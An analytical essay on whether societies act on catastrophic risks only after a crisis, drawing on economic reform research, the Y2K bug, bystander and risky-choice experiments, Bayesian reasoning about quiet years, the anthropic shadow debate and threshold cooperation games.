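# Does it take a crisis to make people act on catastrophic risk?

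## The claim that people act only after a crisis

Many writers on politics and risk hold that societies make sacrifices to guard against a large danger only after it has hurt them or come close enough to frighten them. Economists use the idea to explain why governments keep failing policies for decades and then drop them within a year. Others apply it to catastrophic risks, which could harm a large population, a whole economy or all of humanity. If the idea is right, warnings alone will never be enough to make societies accept the sacrifices needed to reduce those risks.

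The best-known statement of this claim comes from the American economist Milton Friedman, in his 1982 preface to a new edition of his book *Capitalism and Freedom*. The blog post *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023) reproduces the passage. Friedman complained that private bodies, and especially governments, live under a "tyranny of the status quo". "Only a crisis — actual or perceived — produces real change," he wrote, and what people then do depends on "the ideas that are lying around". He saw it as his job to keep alternatives available until they could be adopted.

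Friedman may not have meant his sentence about crisis to be as absolute as it sounds on its own. Carolina Journal's *Placing Milton Friedman's famous crisis comment in context* covers a lecture by the economist Edward Lopez, who held that Friedman did not think reform required a crisis and mainly wanted people to develop strong ideas in advance.

The other standard version is a remark commonly attributed to Jean Monnet, the French official often called the founding father of Europe: people accept change only when they face necessity, and they see necessity only when a crisis is upon them. *Crises are Opportunities* applies this to Monnet's own project, since the nations of Europe realised only after two devastating wars that they had to do something to prevent a third. An opinion piece in Recharge, a renewable energy publication, makes the much weaker claim that European leaders seem to agree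 faster when a crisis is close, which does not imply that they agree only then.

In this report, a crisis is a sudden harmful or threatening event that many people notice at the same time. A near miss, an event that could have become a disaster but did not, counts as a crisis if it frightened the public, but not if it remained secret. An early warning is a public or documented claim, made before the harm, that a specific danger exists. Early action is prevention that requires a significant sacrifice, such as money or time, and is taken before the danger causes the harm it is meant to prevent. Complacency is more confidence in safety than the evidence supports, so a person who looked at good evidence and stayed calm was not complacent, even if events later went badly.

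### Why prevention waits

Sensible people can delay acting on a shared danger because preventing it is a collective action problem. Everyone gains if everyone contributes, but each gains by leaving the cost to others. Suppose that ten countries face the same danger, and that every million any one of them spends on prevention saves each of the ten 0.3 million in expected losses. If all ten spend a million, each comes out 2 million ahead. A country that spends nothing while the other nine pay comes out 2.7 million ahead, and a country that pays alone loses 0.7 million. In this example, every government does best by not paying, whatever the others do, so nothing is spent on prevention.

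A crisis can break the deadlock by raising a government's estimate of the danger. If the estimate quadruples after a bad year, the government will expect its own million to save it 1.2 million, and it will pay even if no other government does. But a treaty that penalises countries for holding back could do the same without a crisis. The example also leaves out timing, which further weakens the incentive to pay for prevention. The cost falls in this year's budget, while the benefit is that a disaster doesn't happen later, perhaps under a different government.

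### Necessary, sufficient or just likelier

"People act only after a crisis" can mean that a crisis is necessary for action. People who repeat it often seem to believe that a crisis is also sufficient. Or they may mean only that a crisis makes action more likely. Different observations would refute each of these claims.

| | People act | People do not act |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis came first | Compatible with all the readings | Refutes "a crisis is sufficient" |
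| No crisis came first | Refutes "a crisis is necessary" | Compatible with all the readings |

The claim that a crisis makes action likelier is about rates, so no single case can refute it. Suppose 20 dangers produced a crisis and people acted on 12 of them, while 80 produced none and people acted on 8. The rates of action are 60 percent and 10 percent, so action is more common after a crisis. But the 8 dangers that people acted on without a crisis refute the claim that a crisis is necessary, and the 8 crises that led to no action refute the claim that a crisis is sufficient. If people had acted on 48 of the 80 dangers that produced no crisis, the two rates would be equal and the claim that a crisis makes action likelier would fail too. A collection of famous reforms that followed famous disasters includes only cases with both a crisis and action, so it cannot show which of the three claims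 is correct. The political scientist Thomas Birkland's measurements of how disasters affect public agendas, and economists' statistical tests of crisis and reform, are attempts to provide better evidence.

Some countries have reformed their economies without a crisis, and at least one went through several crises before reforming. In *Understanding Economic Policy Reform*, a survey of the research, Rodrik (1996) cites Australia, Colombia and Portugal, which the economist John Williamson and the political scientist Stephan Haggard had listed as reforming without a crisis. Brazil went to the brink of hyperinflation several times before its politicians dealt with the problem. Williamson had asked a group of senior officials to check a list of hypotheses about reform against their own experience. The first was that "policy reforms emerge in response to crisis". He and Haggard concluded that none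 of the hypotheses was necessary or sufficient for successful reform.

Rodrik gave a reason to believe that a crisis makes reform more likely. He defined a political cost-benefit ratio, the amount of income that a reform shifts between groups divided by what it adds to the economy's efficiency. For the removal of an import tariff, the ratio is roughly 1/(μεt), where t is the tariff rate, μ is the share of the affected imports in domestic consumption and ε measures how strongly import demand responds to price. With t = 0.5, μ = 0.2 and ε = 2, the ratio is 5, so five pesos change hands for every peso of gain, and the people who lose them will fight the reform. If the same country has triple-digit inflation, which hurts nearly everybody, the government can bundle the tariff cut with a stabilisation programme that raises all incomes by 10 percent. The ratio for the whole bundle is well below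 1. The crisis therefore makes it politically easier to pass a reform that has little to do with the crisis, though somebody still has to want that reform and include it in the bundle.

### Kingdon's policy window

The American political scientist John Kingdon gave a fuller account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of how issues reach the attention of the US federal government. According to the study guide from SuperSummary, he started from the "garbage can model" of Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, which describes decisions in organisations where preferences are unclear, the technology is uncertain and participants come and go. In Kingdon's version, there are three streams in government, largely independent of one another. In the first, officials come to see some conditions as problems. In the second, specialists develop and revise proposals, often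 with no particular problem in mind. The third is politics, which changes with elections and shifts in public mood.

Large change becomes possible when officials recognise a problem, a workable solution exists, and the politics are favourable, all at the same time. Kingdon called such a moment a policy window. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, reviewing current research on Kingdon's model, stress that the window is often brief and that someone still has to connect the problem, the solution and the politics while it is open.

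A crisis is one way for a problem to get noticed. Political scientists call it a focusing event when it is sudden, rare and harmful and draws public and official attention to a problem. Kingdon described two other ways. Officials watch routine indicators, such as costs or disease rates, and they get feedback from existing programmes. A worsening indicator can therefore prompt action without a disaster, at least in principle, and an election can bring in people who already wanted to act. This explains the cases in the bottom left corner of the table, where people acted without a crisis. The cases in the top right corner, where a crisis led to no action, occur when nobody has a usable proposal or the people in power oppose the one on offer. Friedman made much the same point when he wrote that what people do in a crisis depends on the ideas lying around, which is hard to reconcile with his more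 often quoted sentence that only a crisis produces real change.

Action also requires more than attention. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), a review of this research, distinguishes getting an idea onto the agenda from formally adopting it as policy. A month of hearings and headlines after a disaster is agenda-setting, and whether it counts as action depends on what governments then pass, fund and keep.

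### What makes the claim hard to test

Rodrik raised the most damaging objection, that "reform follows crisis" is close to a tautology. Reform becomes an issue only when people think current policies are failing, and a crisis is an extreme case of failing policy. He wrote that reform following crisis is no more surprising than "smoke following fire". The claim is also nearly impossible to refute. If a country in crisis has not reformed, defenders of the claim can always reply that the crisis was not yet severe enough. Luiz Carlos Bresser Pereira, briefly Brazil's finance minister in 1987, gave this explanation for the failure of his own fiscal package.

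Rodrik's figures show how widely the crises counted as "severe enough" to bring reform can vary. Bolivia stabilised its economy in 1985 after annualised inflation of 23,455 percent, Peru in 1990 after 12,378 percent, Mexico in 1987–88 after 159 percent and India in 1991 after 16 percent. The comparison is rough because inflation is only one sign of economic trouble, but a threshold that can lie anywhere between 16 and 23,455 percent can't be used to predict when a country will reform. In Rodrik's view, a theory needs to explain why South Korea's politicians change course at the slightest hint of a crisis and Brazil's do not. He preferred a model by Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen in which groups hold out against each other over who will bear the burden of stabilisation, and hold out longer the more unequal they expect that burden to be. An observer could at least check how unequal the expected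 burden is before the reform happens.

The objection is weaker for catastrophic risks. A policy usually has to be going wrong before anyone reforms it, but a government can stock vaccine against a virus before it has infected any of its citizens. Researchers should still decide what counts as a crisis before checking whether anybody acted. Friedman's phrase "actual or perceived" breaks this rule, because anyone who spends serious money on prevention presumably perceives a serious threat. Every case of early action then becomes a response to a perceived crisis, and no case can count against his claim.

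Hindsight also distorts the evidence. After a disaster, investigators and journalists look for people who saw it coming and nearly always find some. Nobody holds an inquiry into a disaster that did not happen, so the people who warned of it are forgotten. If a hundred experts each warn of a different catastrophe and one occurs, the public will remember one expert as a prophet and the people who ignored him as fools, though each warning had only a one in a hundred chance of being right. A fair test has to include the warnings that were not followed by a disaster. It also has to take into account what the unworried experts knew at the time, since some of them will have had good reasons not to worry.

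### The year 2000 bug

In the preparedness paradox, successful prevention looks unnecessary because no disaster occurred. The year 2000 computer bug, or Y2K, is a useful example because informed people still disagree about what happened.

In the 1960s programmers began writing years with two digits to save expensive storage. A program that compares or subtracts such dates works until the century turns, when it treats 00 as 1900. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Thomas (2017) describes an error that wasn't fixed in time. In 2000, the payroll software at Berlin's German Opera treated a child born in 1995 as a 95-year-old, and the parents lost a family subsidy.

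Programmers had talked about the Year 2000 bug since the 1980s, but for years this led to little action. In a British survey of 535 organisations in May 1995, 70 percent of IT managers were fully aware of the bug, compared with 15 percent of senior managers, and only 8 percent of the organisations had done a full audit. Some small failures helped to raise the alarm, but no disaster did. Thomas recounts that by 1997 most audit firms had written to clients that auditors could not approve their accounts unless their critical systems were certified, and that this got the attention of boards. President Clinton set up a council on the problem in February 1998.

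The total cost is uncertain. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, gives the US Commerce Department's estimate of about $100 billion for American government and business, and repeats a magazine journalist's figure of $500 billion for the world. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* puts the worldwide cost at about $300 billion. Thomas gives that whole range and admits the evidence for it is poor.

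Then very little failed. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem counted hundreds of reported faults, including late Medicare payments, double billing by some credit card companies and a degraded spy satellite, but no serious disruption. In the worst case in Thomas's long list, software at nine British hospitals got patients' ages wrong. More than 150 pregnant women received incorrect test results, and some at high risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome were told they needed no further tests. Companies and governments had no reason to advertise their failures, so there were probably more than anyone knows of. Robert Bennett, the committee's chairman, told the Senate that many people abroad were embarrassed, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

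The New Year could have been quiet because the repairs worked or because there had never been much to repair. Places that did few repairs help to distinguish these explanations, and they provide the sceptics' best evidence. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005), an Australian economist, concluded that most of the money was wasted, as he had argued since before the date. He pointed above all to Italy, whose official Y2K body first met in February 1999. One British task force advised travellers to stay away from Italy and Germany for five weeks around the New Year. Little went wrong in either country, or in the many small businesses and schools that had done nothing to prepare.

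Defenders of the spending have several answers. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (March 2000) attributes developing countries' good luck to lower dependence on technology and more practice in coping with breakdowns. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem admitted that the calm abroad was "somewhat surprising". It suggested that outsiders had known little about other countries' systems, that much of the repair work took place in the last two months of 1999, that multinational companies had fixed their own sites and pushed their hosts to make progress, and that contingency plans had worked better than expected. Thomas, who had led Deloitte & Touche's Y2K consulting services, added that latecomers used tools others had paid for. The cost of repairs fell from $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996 to a few pennies by the end. The latecomers were free-riding, as the ten-country example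 predicts, though here it did no harm.

Thomas also cites figures suggesting that Italy was not so idle. Spending in 1999 was about $195 per telephone line in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela, with lines serving as a crude stand-in for the number of computers. But these figures, from the research firm IDC, cover only one year. IDC put American spending at $34 billion for 1999 and, in an estimate that the Senate committee cites, at $134 billion overall. If the two estimates are comparable, the Americans had done three quarters of their spending before 1999, and the true gap with Italy may have been much wider than two to one.

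Quiggin found the defenders' answers weak. Italy had many computers, and if old code was the danger, countries with older systems should have suffered more. If the danger lay in vast numbers of individual devices that each needed checking, borrowed tools could not have saved the countries that started late. And if borrowing did work, Australia could have waited and borrowed too. These are good arguments against the blanket approach but weaker ones against repairing the systems on which lives or whole companies depended, and Quiggin himself made an exception for a few such systems.

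Engineers could also get around the paradox, without comparing countries, by setting a system's clock forward to see what failed. When a Swedish nuclear plant did this in mid-1998, Thomas reports, its computers failed to recognise the date and shut the reactor down. When Chrysler did it at an assembly plant in 1997, the security system stopped anyone from getting in or out. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. Only 83 used dates, and 4 percent of those, about three devices, had date faults. The most apocalyptic predictions were about chips embedded in equipment. In late 1998 and early 1999, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem heard forecasts that 2 to 3 percent of these would fail, but testing in the last quarter of 1999 brought the forecast down to 0.001 percent. So the faults were real and a few were serious, but in embedded equipment they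 were far rarer than the people spending the money had believed. I think some of the repair work was necessary and some was not, but nobody did the cost-benefit study that could show how much of it was necessary.

Some people had seen this in advance, and they show why unconcern differs from complacency. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson examined the systems of his own university, a federation of more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, and published the results three weeks before the date. In *The Millennium Bug: Reasons not to Panic*, Anderson (1999) complained of "a lot of noise" and "little hard data". Quiggin worked from a forecast by the consultancy Gartner, which expected 35 percent of all failures to occur during 1999 and so implied about twice as many in 2000. By his count no critical system failed in 1999, so the forecast implied that none would fail in 2000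 either.

People who discuss the paradox usually worry that the public will see no disaster, decide that the money was wasted, and refuse to pay next time. Thomas notes that people do now cite Y2K as a reason to ignore expert warnings about climate change. But Quiggin identified an opposite effect. A manager who argued for waiting and fixing faults as they appeared would be blamed if anything broke, while one who argued for checking everything ran almost no risk, because a quiet New Year would look like proof of success. When nobody can tell good prevention from needless prevention, people can do too little or too much without being punished for it. In *Y2K*, a look back after twenty-five years, Quiggin found that hardly anyone on either side had changed their mind.

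Whether or not the effort was the right size, Y2K belongs in the bottom left corner of the table. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars before the harm was due, without an earlier disaster to prompt them, which refutes the claim that a crisis is necessary. But Y2K was an unusually easy case. The danger had a date, the remedy was known, and the collective action problem was mild because a company that repaired its own payroll system kept most of the benefit. Few catastrophic risks have any of these features.

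Sceptics of the Y2K problem advised people to "fix on failure", which is how people deal with most dangers. This usually works well, as when engineers learn from a bridge that fell or regulators from a bank that collapsed. But if the first full occurrence of a danger could kill everyone, or wreck the institutions that would have to respond, there may be nobody left to fix anything. If a crisis is necessary for action, the only hope against such a danger is a smaller event that comes first and frightens people enough to act, which writers on AI call a "warning shot". Otherwise, people can act on the evidence they already have.

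## Why people who are warned often do nothing

In the ten-country example, every government understood the danger and still had a reason not to pay. Psychologists and economists have studied this reason and several others in experiments. A warned person may see that nobody else looks worried, or may have worked for years without anything going wrong. Some of the inaction in these experiments is a mistake, but a careful person with the same evidence would sometimes do nothing too.

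### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the American psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published an experiment on how people react to a possible emergency when other people are present. According to a psychology textbook from the college CNM, participants filled in a questionnaire in a small room, either alone or in groups of three. After a few minutes the experimenters let in white smoke through a wall vent and watched through a one-way mirror as it filled the room.

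In an experiment described in the forum post *Bystander Apathy*, 75 percent of people who sat alone in a room left to report smoke. When three real participants sat together, someone reported it in only 38 percent of groups (three out of eight, according to CNM). When a participant sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10 percent reported it, and the rest stayed even as the room grew hazy.

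The drop in reporting among groups of three is larger than it looks. If three people each have a 75 percent chance of reporting smoke and ignore each other, at least one will report it 98 percent of the time. For the group's rate to fall to 38 percent, each person's chance would have to fall to about 15 percent. That is close to the 10 percent for people who sat with actors, so ordinary strangers seem to have held each other back almost as much as the deliberately passive actors did. With only eight groups, the true rate could be well above or below 38 percent, but it is very unlikely to be near 98 percent.

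The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which each member of a group has private doubts but sees the others looking calm and wrongly concludes that they are not worried. Three participants who see smoke coming from a vent may not know whether it means a fire or a harmless fault. Each tries to look calm while checking the other two, and takes their apparent calm as evidence that nothing is wrong.

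Another explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person leaves it to others to act. FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, a chapter from an open-science teaching project, lists it among Latané and Darley's explanations for why bystanders fail to help, along with the inhibiting effect of other people's presence. Diffusion probably explains less in the smoke-filled room than when a stranger needs help, because the smoke threatened the participants themselves and it makes little sense to rely on two people who are plainly doing nothing. FORRT also notes that personality and background had little influence on people's willingness to help, so the passive participants were probably not unusually timid or careless.

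The podcast Skeptoid describes a study of video recordings of real public conflicts in three places. At least one bystander intervened about 90 percent of the time, and intervention was most likely when the most bystanders were present. These findings contradict the smoke experiment less directly than they seem to, because each person may be less likely to act in a crowd even though the victim is more likely to get help. In a crowd of 20, for example, someone will step in 90 percent of the time if each person has only an 11 percent chance of doing so. A fight is also easy to recognize, so bystanders don't need to study each other's faces to find out what is happening.

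The experiment is therefore most relevant to dangers that are still ambiguous, as catastrophic risks often are for years. Even then the comparison is loose, because the participants were strangers with a few minutes to react, while experts on a risk can talk to each other and publish their doubts. One person was enough to report the smoke, but most large dangers require many people to act. Researchers can still test whether pluralistic ignorance is keeping a profession quiet. If it is, an anonymous survey should find much more worry than the members express in public. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has applied the experiment to warnings about AI, and the researcher Katja Grace has disputed the comparison.

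### Learning the odds from experience

People also stay passive because nothing has happened to them so far. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) asked 100 students at the Technion in Haifa to choose between pairs of gambles. Half read the possible outcomes and their probabilities on a screen. The other half learned about the gambles by clicking two buttons, each of which drew a random outcome from one gamble. They could click as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money.

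One of the six problems resembles a decision about prevention. Participants could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, so the certain loss is slightly better. Of the students who read the odds, 64 percent chose the certain loss, compared with 28 percent of those who sampled outcomes.

The same thing happened when the rare outcome was a prize. Sixty-four percent of the readers chose a 2.5 percent chance of winning 32 points over a 25 percent chance of winning 3, but only 12 percent of the samplers did. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in five. According to prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of risky choice, people give small probabilities more weight than they deserve. The readers'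 choices fit that pattern, but the samplers chose as if they gave small probabilities too little weight.

Small samples explain much of this. The median participant clicked only 15 times, or about seven times per button, and could easily miss a rare outcome. Even in larger samples, a rare event is more likely to turn up too seldom than too often. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a gamble in which one outcome has a 10 percent chance. On average they should see that outcome twice. Of the 1,000, 285 do, 323 see it more often, and 392 see it once or never. In the prevention problem, 12 of the 25 samplers saw the large loss less often than its odds implied, and all 12 took the gamble. Only 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as its odds implied took the gamble.

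Participants also gave too much weight to recent experience. The second half of a participant's draws predicted 75 percent of final choices, while the first half predicted only 59 percent. A rare event has seldom happened recently, so this habit reduces its influence even on people who have seen it.

Other researchers have questioned whether the participants misjudged anything. Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that sampling error could explain the gap, because people gave proper weight to what they had seen but had happened to see too few rare events. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, replied that the underweighting goes beyond sampling error. If people only lack data, a longer record should fix the problem, but it won't if they also discount what they know. Reading the odds in advance does not seem to protect people for long. When they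 choose repeatedly between a sure loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, they prefer the sure loss at first, but switch to preferring the risk after fewer than five rounds with feedback.

This can make experienced professionals calmer than novices who know the same statistics. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a childhood vaccine that causes high fever in up to 1 child in 1,000 and seizures in about 1 in 14,000. Parents who look up these numbers may worry. A doctor knows the numbers too, but also remembers many children who were fine. If a doctor has vaccinated 2,000 children, there is an 87 percent chance that none of them had a seizure.

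The doctor is right to recommend the vaccine, and a parent who refuses it for fear of seizures is giving a tiny risk too much weight. Whether to trust a calm expert depends on whether the expert's experience was long enough to have included the danger. Two thousand vaccinations should include about two high fevers, but a disaster that happens once in two centuries will usually not occur during an expert's forty-year career.

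### What thirty quiet years show

Probability theory provides a standard for how much years without a disaster should reassure people. Suppose the chance of a disaster is either 1 percent or 0.1 percent a year, and an engineer initially thinks these equally likely. Thirty years then pass without a disaster.

If the chance is 1 percent, thirty quiet years in a row have a probability of 0.99³⁰, or 74 percent. If it is 0.1 percent, the probability is 0.999³⁰, or 97 percent. The quiet years are nearly as likely under the frightening hypothesis as under the comforting one, so they do little to separate them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the new probability of the 1 percent hypothesis:

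0.5 × 0.74 / (0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.97) ≈ 0.43

After a whole career without a disaster, the engineer's belief in the higher risk should fall only from 50 percent to about 43 percent. The yearly chance of disaster, averaged over the two hypotheses, falls from 0.55 percent to 0.49 percent. Belief in the higher risk should drop to 10 percent only after more than 240 years without a disaster. An engineer who has stopped worrying by the end of a career is much more confident than the evidence justifies.

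A single disaster has a far larger effect. A disaster in any given year is ten times as likely under the 1 percent hypothesis, so if one struck in the thirty-first year, belief in that hypothesis should jump from 43 to 88 percent. A perfectly rational person would therefore become slightly less worried during the quiet years and much more worried after one disaster. This may be part of the reason people take a danger seriously only after it has struck, and doing so is not always foolish. But this does not justify ignoring a 43 percent chance that the risk is high if prevention costs much less than the disaster would.

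It is also easy to count the same experience more than once. A thousand veterans of one financial system have all watched the same thirty years, so their agreement is not a thousand separate pieces of evidence. By contrast, ten similar plants with independent risks would provide 300 plant-years of experience over that time, and if none had an accident, belief in the 1 percent figure should drop to about 6 percent. Both calculations assume that the danger stays constant, so thirty years with one reactor design or one kind of loan prove little about its replacement.

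### Disasters that leave no survivors

The calculation also assumes that somebody would be around to notice the disaster. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that the historical record is misleading about events that could have wiped out humanity or its ancestors, because people can only live on a planet where no such event has been fatal. They will therefore find a reassuring past however dangerous their planet is.

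Ćirković and colleagues give the example of an enormous volcanic eruption that has a 50 percent chance of happening in a given period and that humanity would have a 10 percent chance of surviving. Of 100 planets in this position, 50 would have the eruption, and people would survive on 5 of those. With the 50 unharmed planets, that leaves 55 inhabited planets, only 5 of which have traces of an eruption. The rate seen by survivors is 1 in 11, which understates the true chance of 1 in 2 by a factor of 5.5. If P is the chance of the catastrophe and Q the chance of surviving it, the factor is (1 − P + PQ)/Q, which grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that for events that would certainly kill everyone, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

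They applied the argument mainly to natural hazards that scientists estimate from traces on Earth, such as asteroid craters and volcanic deposits. It does not apply to some other kinds of evidence. For example, astronomers can count the asteroids near Earth with telescopes, and the count does not depend on whether one has already killed anybody.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the argument in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He accepts that survivors of a dangerous history will tend to see fewer eruptions than the true chance would lead them to expect. But long survival is also evidence that the chance was low, and he shows that the two effects cancel out.

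In a larger set of imaginary planets, half are dangerous, with a 1 in 2 chance of an eruption per period, and half are mild, with a 1 in 11 chance. On both kinds, the population has a 10 percent chance of surviving each eruption. After eleven periods, people are still alive on 39 percent of the mild planets and about 0.14 percent of the dangerous ones. An inhabited planet is therefore about 280 times as likely to be mild as dangerous. Now suppose the survivors on one planet study its geology and find exactly one eruption in those eleven periods. That record is nearly four times as common among inhabited dangerous planets as among inhabited mild ones, which reduces the odds to about 72 to 1, still in favour of a mild planet. The survivors should conclude that the true rate is close to the 1 in 11 they observed.

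Thomas reads Ćirković and colleagues as calculating what survivors would see given the true chance of catastrophe, whereas survivors know what they see and want to find the chance. He also asks what somebody on Mars, who was in no danger, should conclude from Earth's history. The Martian would surely treat Earth's long survival as a sign that eruptions are rare or mild. A person on Earth has the same facts and should reach the same conclusion, even though only the Martian could have lived to discover that Earth was dead.

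The dispute is about whether survivors can count their own survival as evidence. Someone who thinks they can't will discard the factor of 280, keep the factor of four, and conclude that the past looks safer than it was. Thomas assumes that people should match their confidence in an event to its known chance, even when the event affects how many people will ever exist, and he admits that this premise will be controversial. His answer seems better, because people rely on the same premise when they reason about coins and accidents, without first working out how the result will change the world's population.

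The two sides can reach very different estimates over billions of years of geology, but they hardly differ over thirty years, because thirty quiet years are weak evidence. If the disaster in the engineer's problem would have killed everyone, Thomas's approach still lowers belief in the higher risk from 50 percent to 43, while refusing to learn anything from survival leaves it at 50.

### Near misses

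A near miss exposes people to a danger without harming them, and it can reassure them more than having no experience of the danger. Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, foam debris had regularly struck shuttles during launch, but the missions had succeeded. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argued that organisations fail to learn from such events because they count them as successes.

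In Dillon and Tinsley's first study, students and people who worked for NASA rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and well above the manager whose project failed, though only luck separated the near miss from the failure. In a later experiment, described in their supplement, all participants saw the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about past near misses. That group was more willing to choose the risky option.

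Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk that people calculate from the risk that they feel. Participants who learned of near misses felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the odds of failure. A near miss can be a good reason to feel safer. If a house stands through ten storms, its owner has learned something about the house. But the owner is justified in feeling safer only if they also think damage is less likely than before.

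The effect also appears with more ordinary hazards. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found that people with information about a near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance. In a second study, about whether to evacuate before a hurricane, the near miss still made people less cautious when the experimenters varied the stated probability of damage. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) reports that the pattern held for professional risk experts as well as for the general public.

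Near misses sometimes frighten people into acting. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) studied when this happens, using stories about a household in a hurricane's path, a Caribbean cruise and an oil rig with a storm approaching. The result depended on how people interpreted the near miss. According to the summary in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015), people who see it as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger and take more risks, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened take more precautions. After a storm, for example, a family might take more precautions if they focus on the tree that fell a metre from the bedroom than if they focus on the house still standing.

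The experiments mostly involved hypothetical choices about familiar hazards, and participants had no house or ship to lose. Generals may not react to a false nuclear alarm the way volunteers react to a story about a cruise. Organisations also have their own reasons for ignoring a near miss, and Tinsley has written that dysfunctional leadership is sometimes to blame. Still, the experiments give reason to doubt that a small accident will automatically serve as a warning. An accident that ends well makes a larger danger credible only if people can see how close it came to ending badly, and an organisation embarrassed by the accident may prefer to describe it as proof that its safeguards worked.

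### Known and unknown thresholds

People who agree that a disaster is coming may still not pay to prevent it. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes a game designed to study this. Six students each received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they all risked losing their remaining money, with a probability they knew in advance.

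When that probability was 90 percent, five groups out of ten reached the target, and the others only just missed it. At 50 percent one group in ten succeeded, and at 10 percent none did. The failures at 10 percent were sensible, because a player who paid a fair share of €20 could keep €20 for certain, while a player in a group that paid nothing could expect to keep €36. At 50 percent the two options were worth the same. At 90 percent paying nothing was worth only €4 on average, yet half the groups still failed. The players in those groups had enough money to reach the target but fell short because each hoped that the others would give a little more.

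In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) asked whether it matters that people know exactly how much prevention is enough. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and up to ten expensive chips at €1, and contribute them to the group. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group's total fell below a threshold, every player lost a large sum, €15 in the basic version. Before contributing, players proposed a group target and announced how much they intended to give, but these pledges were not binding.

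Without a threshold, the game has the same free-rider problem as the ten-country example. A cheap chip costs its buyer €0.10 and returns €0.05 to the buyer but €0.50 to the whole group, so a selfish player buys none.

Adding a threshold of 150 chips, known to everyone, changes the players' incentives. Each player's fair share is 15 chips, ten cheap and five expensive, which cost €6 in total. If the other nine players give their shares, the total is 135, and the last player decides whether the group is safe. By giving nothing, that player would save €6 but lose €15 in the catastrophe, plus €0.75 in returns from the missing chips. Even a selfish player should therefore contribute if the others do. If the others give nothing, one player can't reach 150 alone and should also give nothing. There are two stable outcomes, in which either everybody contributes or nobody does, and everyone prefers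 the first. Economists call this a coordination problem. The players no longer have a reason to cheat, and they need only enough trust to act together. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe".

Suppose instead that the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely. The group would do best to contribute all 200 and be certain of safety. But each chip above the hundredth now lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. With the usual €0.05 added, an expensive chip brings its buyer €0.20 and the whole group €2, but costs €1. The free-rider problem therefore returns, because the group gains from each expensive chip but no selfish player will buy one. Without expensive chips the total can't exceed 100, so cheap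 chips don't reduce the risk either, and selfish players stop buying them too.

Barrett and Dannenberg ran four versions of their experiment, with ten groups in each. In some versions the loss was uncertain and could be anything from €10 to €20.

| Version of the game | Average target proposed | Average pledge per player | Average total contributed | Groups that reached safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
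| Threshold and loss both known | 152 | 14.7 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Loss uncertain | 149 | 14.4 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold uncertain | 166 | 15.8 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Threshold and loss both uncertain | 167 | 15.5 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Players who faced an uncertain threshold proposed and promised more than players who knew the threshold, but gave about half as much. When the threshold was known, 98 percent of players gave at least what they had pledged, while 82 percent gave less than they had pledged when only the threshold was uncertain. Both times that players missed a known threshold, it was because one player broke a promise.

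The participants were less selfish than the theory predicts. Many bought all their cheap chips even when the threshold was uncertain, but this made little difference. Sixteen of the twenty groups with an uncertain threshold left catastrophe certain, and the best of the other four reduced its probability only to 80 percent.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about the location of the threshold made it collapse. This is discouraging for catastrophic risks, because scientists may be able to establish that a danger is terrible long before they can say how much prevention would be enough. Students playing once for a few euros are a poor model of governments that negotiate for decades, but real negotiators rarely have a threshold as clear as the experiment's 150 chips.

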